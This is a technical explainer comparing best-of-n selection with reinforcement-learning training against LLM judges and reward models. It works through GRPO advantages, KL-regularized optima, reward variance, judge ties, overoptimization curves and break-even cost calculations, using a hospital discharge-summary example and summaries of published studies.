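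$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Advantage | −1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1.00 | +1.67 |

The program now adjusts the weights so that summaries 5 to 8 become more probable and summaries 1 to 4 less probable. It does this by taking a small step that increases

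$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in summary $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the clip function holds this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in summary 8 had a probability of 10%, the program gains by raising it to 12% but gains nothing by going further. This keeps one lucky group from changing the policy too much. A real update combines many letters, and the next one starts with fresh summaries from the changed policy.

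Every token in a summary gets the same advantage. If summary 8 is excellent except for one wrong dose, the wrong dose becomes more probable along with the rest. This mostly averages out over many letters, because wrong doses are more common in low-scoring summaries, but it slows learning. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the score among the tokens, giving a larger share to those it calculates had more influence on the judge's verdict. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained this way scored 68.9 on a set of scholarly questions, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO. The judge was a frozen copy of the base policy, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model, although the rubrics supplied with the questions brought in outside knowledge. The method needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial judges.

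### When the scores tie

If the judge gives all eight summaries a 6, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The program adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from the letter, even though the hospital has paid for eight summaries and eight judgments.

Once the policy is good, a pass/fail judge often gives all eight summaries the same verdict. If half of the policy's summaries pass, this happens only 0.8% of the time, but it rises to 43% if 90% pass and 92% if 99% pass. It is also common when nearly all of them fail. The most useful training letters are therefore those for which the policy's summaries pass some of the time.

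Dividing by the spread causes a different problem when scores are nearly tied, because it magnifies small differences. If seven summaries get a 6 and one gets a 7, the one with the 7 has an advantage of +2.65, which is more than summary 8 got for beating the mean by 2.5 points. Its advantage would still be +2.65 if it had scored 6.1. If that tenth of a point is only noise in the judge's scoring, the policy takes a large step in a random direction.

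### What the penalty does

Most training runs also penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy. Liu, Shi and Sun write the objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the score. For any single prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

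$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

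The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose 70% of the base policy's summaries score 4, 25% score 6 and 5% score 8. The table compares the training optimum with best-of-n that breaks ties at random.

| Method | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Training, $\beta = 2$ | 40% | 39% | 21% |
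| Best-of-4 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| Training, $\beta = 1$ | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.3% | 44% | 56% |

### When training and best-of-n are equivalent

The rows look alike because both methods reweight the same base distribution. Best-of-n makes an answer at percentile $u$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable, as the derivation of its KL divergence showed. This factor can also be written as

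$$n u^{n-1} = n\,\exp\big((n-1)\log u\big)$$

which has the same form as the training optimum, with $\log u$ in place of the score and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Best-of-16 is therefore exactly what ideal training would produce with $\beta = 1/15$ if the reward were the logarithm of each answer's percentile. This holds as long as ties between scores are negligible.

With the judge's raw scores as the reward, the two methods agree exactly only if $\log u$ rises linearly with the score, as it would if, for example, the share of answers at or below a given score halved with every point down from the top. Otherwise best-of-n only approximates the training optimum, though often closely. In the table, best-of-16 has an average score of 7.11 and a divergence of 1.58 nats. The training optimum with the same divergence, at a $\beta$ of about 0.8, averages 7.19, the highest any policy can reach without diverging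 further from the base policy. With soft best-of-n, this difference disappears as $n$ grows.

Best-of-n and training respond differently to extreme scores. If the judge gave its top-ranked summaries 80 points instead of 8, best-of-n would return them just as often, because it uses only the ranking, but the policy that maximizes the training objective would produce almost nothing else. Training is therefore more vulnerable to rare answers that the judge greatly overrates.

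These equivalences also assume that the policy can represent the optimum and that training reaches it on every prompt. In practice, training stops before reaching the optimum, and the policy has to apply what it learned from old letters to new ones. Best-of-n doesn't need that learning to carry over, because the judge scores summaries of the new letter directly.

Training can move much further from the starting policy than selection can. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach a divergence of 10 nats. GRPO can reach it with groups of eight, because each update makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely to appear in the next group. It can't reinforce an answer that never appears, so the starting policy's coverage still matters.

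### Training on the answers that best-of-n selected

A simpler method falls between selection and reinforcement learning. The hospital has the policy write sixteen summaries of each of 5,000 letters, keeps the summary the judge scores highest for each letter, and fine-tunes the policy on these 5,000 summaries. This takes 80,000 summaries, compared with 512,000 for a thousand GRPO updates of the size described earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning also has fewer settings to get wrong.

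With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the best-of-16 distribution. A single summary is then as good, on average, as the best of sixteen was before training, so the exchange rate after one round can be at most sixteen, apart from any benefit of learning across letters. In practice it is lower because the policy doesn't copy the winners perfectly.

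The hospital can repeat the process with the new policy. If copying were perfect, each of the new policy's answers would already match the best of four, so the best of four new answers would match best-of-16. Five rounds would match best-of-1,024 with only twenty answers per letter. This makes repeated training very efficient, but it also means training can quickly reach the point where a poor judge does harm.

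Training a policy to imitate only the highest-scoring answers ignores the judge's scores for the rest. Developers can also use the low scores by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and training on the pairs with DPO. Swamy and colleagues used this method to investigate whether training a judge is worth the effort.

### Why not fit the policy to the preferences directly?

Suppose the hospital's doctors have compared 5,000 pairs of summaries. The hospital could fit the policy directly to their choices, or it could fit a judge to them first and then train the policy on the judge's scores. Even if the judge scores a million new summaries written by the policy, those scores contain no information about the doctors' preferences beyond what was already in the 5,000 comparisons.

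Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. They consider a judge whose score is the sum of a language model's log-probabilities for each token:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{1:t-1}) = \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

This judge is already a policy, so one can sample answers from it directly. Suppose each available judge scores answers by their log-probability under an available policy, and each available policy defines such a judge. Fitting the judge to the comparisons then gives $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy found by fitting a policy directly to the same comparisons. If training uses an entropy bonus with a weight of one and no penalty for moving away from a base policy, its optimum is proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

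A similar theorem holds when there is a base policy, in which case direct fitting is DPO, as long as the optimal policies are among those available. Both theorems assume exact optimization and hold for any amount of data. An ordinary reward model has almost the same architecture as the policy and often starts from the same weights, so these conditions aren't far-fetched.

In practice, training a reward model first and then training the policy on its rankings still works better than training the policy directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, starting from about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained one version directly on these pairs with DPO. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and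 worst. Both versions used the same optimizer, settings and starting policy. With GPT-4o judging summaries of 600 posts, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The lead stayed about the same when both versions had only a fraction of the comparisons. Even a policy already trained on the human pairs improved after further training on summaries ranked by the reward model.

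The second version did better without training for longer. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped it, so it's less likely that the extra samples gave it an advantage by making optimization easier. It also fit the human preference data better, even with a penalty for distance from the base policy, so its advantage didn't come only from matching GPT-4o's preferences.

### The case for simple judges

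Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good judge is often simpler than a good policy and therefore easier to learn. The judge can be easier to learn even when both have the same architecture, because neural networks tend to find simple rules first. Training a policy against the judge then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

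For example, a policy might write clear summaries for heart patients and confusing ones for knee patients. If the doctors compared few summaries about knees, direct fitting may not rule this policy out. But no simple judge would prefer it, because a simple rule about clarity applies to both topics. According to the hypothesis, a judge that sums log-probabilities doesn't have this advantage. It has to score every word by how well the text could continue from there, as a value model does, which is nearly as hard as writing the text.

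If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. Judging ROUGE-L perfectly requires the reference for every post, and a model that had the reference could copy it.

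| Task | Gain over direct fitting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | About 1 point |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | None |

Both results agree with the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence than it seems. The reward model didn't have access to the reference summaries, so it was probably a poor judge, and almost any theory predicts that training on a poor judge's scores won't help. The two-word test is better evidence, although two words also limit how much better one policy can be than another.

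Several findings would count against the hypothesis. One would be a large advantage on a task where judging is clearly as hard as writing. Another would be an advantage that persisted no matter how many comparisons the policy trained on, since enough data should eventually determine the right policy without a judge. A third would be a log-probability judge that easily learned to recognize good answers without learning to write them.

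Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that a model can learn to judge answers accurately without being able to produce them. Their task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but believed to be very hard to solve in general. They trained Pythia-1B both as an ordinary reward model and as a judge whose score is the log-probability of an answer relative to the base policy. The ordinary model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly and the log-probability judge ranked 99.3% correctly, but the log-probability judge couldn't produce a single correct route.

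Such a judge can rank answers correctly and still rarely write a correct one. To rank right answers above wrong ones by a fixed margin, it only has to make the right ones a constant factor more probable than they are under the base policy. If the base policy finds a correct route once in a billion attempts and the factor is 20, the judge would still need about 50 million attempts to find one.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the judge's sensitivity to exact wording. They trained an ordinary reward model and a log-probability judge to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, then paraphrased the answers. The reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-probability judge was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Making one word more probable takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, including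 its synonyms, so training can lower the scores of answers that mean the same thing as the preferred one. In more realistic tests the gap was much smaller, and the log-probability judges did as well as the reward models or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

This offers another explanation for the results on summaries. Direct fitting trains a policy that is also a log-probability judge. If that judge learns too much about wording and too little about meaning, an ordinary reward model would guide the policy better on new summaries. But a fault in how models learn words should also matter for two-word summaries, where the advantage nearly vanished. Neither explanation fits all the results, and both could be partly right. Both suggest that the hospital should train an ordinary reward model on the doctors' comparisons instead of relying only on DPO,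 unless the outputs are very short.

### A good judge for picking can be a poor one for training

For best-of-n, the judge only has to put the best answer first. The size of its lead doesn't matter, and a judge that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers from the policy:

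$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A judge that scores three summaries 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03 may rank them perfectly, yet a policy trained on those scores may improve very slowly.

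To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the scores of several judges. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. Some of the judges were trained on the policy's answers and some on answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together, which keeps the ranking but lowers the variance. The researchers put all the scores on the same scale before measuring the variance.

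| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed judge was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than some judges that got a third of the pairs wrong. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect judges raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect judges and sometimes fell. After one pass, the correlation between a judge's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94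 with that gain, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. These figures cover only a handful of judges, one of them built to show that an accurate judge can improve a policy slowly, so they may not be typical.

The main runs used an algorithm that subtracts the mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the score differences, so low variance probably matters less with GRPO. But GRPO can't recover differences lost to rounding, such as when the judge rounds 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03 to 6.

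The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. A judge that mainly checks whether a summary lists every drug will give widely varying scores to a policy that sometimes omits drugs, and nearly identical scores to one that almost never does. In a second experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the best judge depended on the starting policy. For every policy, training against the judge with the highest variance raised that judge's scores the most, but the judge was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

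### What public rankings of judges can predict

Developers often choose a reward model from a public ranking. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks reward models on 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the judge must find the one good answer among four. The ranking predicts how well a judge picks among answers. When 113 reward models each chose from the same sets of sixteen answers on seven benchmarks, the correlation between a model's ranking score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

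The ranking was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues took 17 of the reward models and trained the same policy against each with PPO (proximal policy optimization). Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The weakest judges produced weaker policies, but judges with ranking scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same kind of preference data.

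Some high-ranking judges did much worse than this. The policy was an early version of Tülu 3, and results dropped most when the judge had started from Llama Instruct, a different model built from the same base. Results also dropped when the judge had learned from prompts other than those used to train the policy. These judges were still good at picking among responses. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top judge's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished judge.

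The experiment doesn't show why a shared origin matters. A judge built from the policy may be better at telling that policy's typical answers apart, which would fit the findings on variance. Or the policy may move during training towards text that an unrelated judge scores inaccurately. Best-of-16 wouldn't reveal this problem, because its answers all come from the unchanged policy.

### How the judge's instructions affect training

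When the judge is a prompted language model, the developer can change its scores by asking for them differently. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* used GRPO, with eight answers per question, to compare several ways of asking. In the standard setup, the judge considered one rubric item at a time, wrote a short critique and answered true or false.

The study counted two kinds of ties. The first is the share of answer pairs within a group that have the same score. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%, but the group still teaches the policy something. The second is the share of groups in which all eight scores are the same, which teach it nothing. Asking about all the rubric items in one call is cheaper, but with a small judge it produced far more ties of both kinds on science questions:

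| Policy and judge | Tied pairs, one item at a time | Tied pairs, all at once | Uniform groups, one item at a time | Uniform groups, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge with 3 billion parameters | 32.5% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judge with 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge with 20 billion parameters | 32.8% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
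| Qwen3-1.7B, judge with 20 billion parameters | 28.9% | 35.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

In the second row, the policy learned nothing from a third of the groups, but its final scores on the two science tests fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points out of 100. The remaining groups provided enough information for most of the improvement, so the ties mainly wasted computation.

Having the judge rate each rubric item from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, reduced tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which on its own is weak evidence because chance would produce a result at least that good 23% of the time. With the larger judge, however, they did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. This fits the idea that making finer distinctions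 can make a judge more useful for training, even if it makes slightly more mistakes.

A judge that produced fewer ties didn't always train a better policy. When the small judge gave its verdict before its critique instead of after, tied pairs on medical questions rose from 36.3% to 43.7% for one policy and from 38.0% to 45.5% for the other, but the trained policies did slightly better on all four medical comparisons. The researchers suggest that writing a faulty critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Most of the gains are only a point or two, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

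A hospital can check most of this before it pays for training. It could have the policy write eight summaries of each of 200 letters, have the judge score all 1,600, and then count the ties and measure the spread of scores for each letter. The doctors could also compare a few hundred pairs of these summaries to see how often the judge agrees with them. Agreement on the policy's own writing matters more than the judge's place in a public ranking. If all eight summaries get the same score for many letters, a 0 to 10 scale or harder letters may help. If the judge often disagrees with the doctors, the hospital should fix that first, because with a wider spread the policy would only learn the judge's mistakes faster. The hospital should repeat the check partway through training, when the summaries have changed and the judge may no longer be able to tell them apart.

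## Selection and training compared with the same judge

The hospital can use its judge's scores to pick among the base policy's summaries or to train the policy. In theory the two methods can produce nearly the same distribution of answers, but in practice the result depends on the judge's errors, how well the training works, and how often the base policy is right. The most useful experiments keep the judge and the base policy fixed and change only the method.

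### Two early experiments

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first comparisons of this kind in *WebGPT*. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. They first trained a base policy to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. They used the reward model both to pick the best of 64 answers and to train the base policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

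People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the base policy 68% of the time. They preferred the trained policy's answers to the base policy's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so selection gained more than twice as much as training.

Picking also used about 64 times as much computation per question, which is one of the reasons Nakano and colleagues give for the result. Another is that web searches are unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more pages, and the judge can compare what each attempt found. The judge was also trained mostly on answers from the base policy and from best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the trained policy's answers. Finally, reinforcement learning has more settings to tune. The base policy needed tuning too, and careful tuning closed much of the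 gap the researchers first saw between it and the trained policy. A developer who skips that step may credit training with an improvement that a better sampling temperature would have brought.

*WebGPT* compared the two methods at only a few points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as each method optimizes harder against a judge. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters served as the true reward. This reference judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller judge, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the reference judge.

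Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The true reward, counted from the base policy's average, closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For each curve, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the reward. The two methods have different values of both. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for training. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward would peak at $d = 2$. That is a divergence of $d^2 = 4$ nats, or about 150 answers, and drawing more would lower the true reward. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully at $n =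 60{,}000$. The training formula probably fails very close to the base policy, because its slope approaches infinity there.

Training took far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline from it. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with $\log n$. In training, each update starts from the previous policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward, for example by preferring one synonym to another. A trained policy at 10 nats is therefore not necessarily more overoptimized than best-of-n at 4 nats.

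The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same judge score rather than the same divergence. At first, training needed a larger rise in the judge's score to match the true reward of best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher true reward. A developer can therefore learn more from the judge's score than from the divergence about how far either method has optimized against the judge. Adding a KL penalty to training did not measurably improve true reward at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

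The design makes the experiment cheap but a little artificial. The reference judge labelled every pair without noise and had the same kind of architecture as the judges trained on its labels. Doctors disagree with each other, and a judge trained on their choices may make different kinds of errors.

### Picking actions for a robot

Robotics researchers face the same choice. A learned value function takes a robot's situation and a possible action and predicts the total future reward, so it acts as a judge of actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways of using such a function after training it on recorded behavior:

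- *Picking*: a policy that imitates the recordings proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest value.
- *Weighted imitation*: a policy imitates the recordings, with more weight on the actions that the value function prefers.
- *Gradient training*: the program calculates which small change to an action would raise its value and adjusts the policy in that direction, with a penalty for straying from the recordings.

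The table shows four of the sixteen combinations of task and value function. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Picking | Weighted imitation | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, varied low-quality data | 140 | 99 | 191 |
| Kitchen tasks | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| Large maze, changing goals | 51 | 37 | 58 |
| Large maze, fixed task | 24 | 12 | 17 |

Whether training beat picking depended on the training method. Across all sixteen, gradient training beat picking thirteen times, tied twice and lost once, while weighted imitation won only six times and lost nine.

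Gradient training does not carry over directly to text because it relies on small changes to the numbers that make up an action, and words can't be changed by small amounts. Methods such as GRPO learn from the scores of complete samples, so they don't get the same detailed information from the judge about what to change.

Park and colleagues also found that trained policies often failed in situations the recordings didn't cover. When they kept the value function and used it to adjust each action just before the robot took it, performance improved on many tasks. This suggests a judge can still be useful after training, especially for unusual requests.

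### How many samples is one trained answer worth?

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison so far, for models that generate images. The base policy was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained policy was a public version of it called Flow-GRPO. The training reward came from an object detector with fixed rules, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colors and positions. This judge is much narrower than one that grades discharge summaries, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

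The study measures how many images from the base model each of several picking methods needs to match one image from the trained policy. This number is called the exchange rate here. The study used 398 test prompts that were not in the policy's training data. An image counted as correct only if two automatic reference judges, a vision-language model and a different object detector, both accepted it.

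| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Base policy, one image | 41.2% |
| Base policy, a vision-language model picks from 16 | 58.8% |
| Trained policy, one image | 68.0% |
| Base policy, a perfect picker chooses from 16 | 75.6% |
| Trained policy, a vision-language model picks from 16 | 77.8% |

A perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, needs 7.5 images from the base model to match one image from the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). No such picker exists in practice. Bhatnagar used an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers one yes-or-no question about each image. When it picked from 16 images, its accuracy was 9.3 points lower than that of a single image from the trained model. Doubling the number of images to 32 raised its accuracy only to 60.3%, so most of the problem was that the picker failed to recognize correct images.

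Bhatnagar also used the training reward to pick from 16 images on the 258 prompts with objects it can detect. Its pick was correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% for one image from the base model and 54.6% for one image from the policy trained on the same reward. The reward was thus more useful for training than for picking, possibly because picking favors whichever image the detector happens to overrate, while the policy learns what high-scoring images have in common across thousands of prompts, so some of the random errors cancel out.

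The reverse can happen when the judge is very accurate. In a second task, the models had to draw a given text, and the reward came from a program that reads the text in the image and compares it with the request. When this program picked the best of the base policy's images, the base policy needed only 5.6 images to match a policy trained on the same reward.

Three people who didn't know which model had made each image also checked the main comparison. They found the practical picker 5.5 points behind the trained policy in one check and 6.5 in another. The gap was therefore real, but smaller than the 9.3 points from the automatic judges, which made different errors on the two methods. A picker with 38 billion parameters was only 2.3 points behind, and the interval for that gap includes zero.

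These averages combine two very different kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, and the rest do not. The table shows how far people judged the chosen base image to be ahead of (+) or behind (−) one trained image, in percentage points.

| Who picks, and from how many base images | No position (319 prompts) | Position (79 prompts) |
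|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision-language model, 16, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Smaller vision-language model, 16, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model, 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The automatic judges as perfect picker, 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For prompts without a position, a person found a correct image among the first three base images about as often as a single trained image was correct. For prompts with a position, a person found a correct image among eight base images for 52% of prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92%. The last row may favor the base policy somewhat, because one person judged each prompt's base images in sequence. Still, no way of picking among the base images closes a gap of 34 to 48 points.

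An average exchange rate can therefore be misleading. The hospital might find that four samples are enough for letters about routine operations, but that even fifty don't help with letters that list a dozen interacting drugs. It should measure the rate separately for each kind of letter.

Bhatnagar also counted the prompts each policy could solve in up to 128 tries. Both policies solved 362 prompts, neither solved 13, the trained policy alone solved 20, and the base policy alone solved 3. The base policy then got 1,024 tries at the 20 prompts that only the trained policy had solved, and it solved half of them. Most of the prompts it still couldn't solve combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

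### When training pays for itself

If $C$ is the cost of training and $c$ is the cost of one sample, training becomes cheaper than best-of-n after

$$M = \frac{C}{(n-1)\,c}$$

requests, because the trained policy saves $n-1$ samples each time. In Bhatnagar's setup, an image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, and the picker adds 0.04 seconds. With 1,000 GPU-hours of training and $n = 16$, this gives

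$$M = \frac{1{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{15 \times 1.79} \approx 134{,}000$$

The judge costs almost nothing here, but a generative judge that reads a page and writes a critique can easily cost as much as the policy. If each judge call costs $s$, best-of-n costs $n(c+s)$ per request, and the formula becomes

$$M = \frac{C}{n(c+s) - c}$$

If scoring a response takes as long as sampling it ($s = c = 1.75$ seconds), training uses less total compute than selection after about 66,000 requests, half the earlier figure. But a slow judge also adds to the compute needed for training, because it has to score every training sample. If 400 of the 1,000 GPU-hours went into sampling, scoring would add another 400, and the threshold would rise to about 93,000 requests. At fifty requests a day, the hospital would need five years to reach it, and by then it would probably want a newer base policy.

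Training compute varies widely between methods. Flow-GRPO took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code repository, so it breaks even with selection after about 267,000 requests. A newer method reportedly reaches a similar benchmark score after 90 GPU-hours on faster chips. Even if each of those hours counts as three on the slower chips, it breaks even after about 36,000 requests.

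The right value of $n$ for this calculation is the exchange rate. If four samples match the trained policy, comparing its cost with that of sixteen makes training look five times as attractive as it is, and the true break-even point is about 670,000 requests. If best-of-n never matches the trained policy, as on the position prompts, there is no break-even point, and the hospital has to decide how much the better answers are worth. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex, but there the two could replace each other at a steady rate.

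### Does training add new answers?

Best-of-n can only match a trained policy if the base policy sometimes writes equally good answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to find answers it could not have sampled before. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. It uses pass@k, which is the same measure as pass@n.

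*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, which Yue and colleagues published in 2025. Trained models solved more problems with one try, but their base models overtook them once both had hundreds of tries. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 tries, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the trained models. This suggests that training makes good answers more frequent but doesn't add new ones.

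The base model may overtake the trained one because a policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. The exact optimum of training with a KL penalty would avoid this. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every prompt, which would raise pass@k for every $k$. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes the interference between prompts with a model in which the policy chooses among strategies that all prompts share.

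Suppose one strategy solves nine problems out of ten, another solves only the tenth, and the base policy uses them 70% and 30% of the time. The base policy is right 66% of the time with one try and almost always right at least once in twenty. Training rewards the first strategy more often, until the policy uses it 99.9% of the time. The policy is then right 90% of the time with one try, but twenty tries help very little, because success over many tries depends mostly on the hardest problems, and the policy hardly ever uses the strategy that solves them.

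Yang examined where gains in single-try accuracy come from by comparing 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from (the base models), using eight answers per problem in mathematics and physics. The study divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the base model had finished all eight answers and got them all wrong. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing in time. A developer can check for this cheaply by giving the base model a higher token limit before paying for training.

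In other experiments, training extended what a model could solve by much more. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. Of the roughly 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model solved more problems with eight samples than the starting model did with 256.

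*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write code that draws pictures. The trained model's lead over an early checkpoint shrank as the number of samples from each increased, but extrapolation suggests that the checkpoint would catch up only at between one million and 100 million samples. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates so far, but matching the trained model this way would clearly take too many samples to be practical.

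Bhatnagar's image results are also evidence against the simplest version of the reweighting theory. On average, training multiplied the odds of a correct image by six, but this factor varied between prompts by much more than chance can explain. Applying the average factor to every prompt predicts an accuracy of 61.5% for the trained policy, but its actual accuracy was 68.0%.

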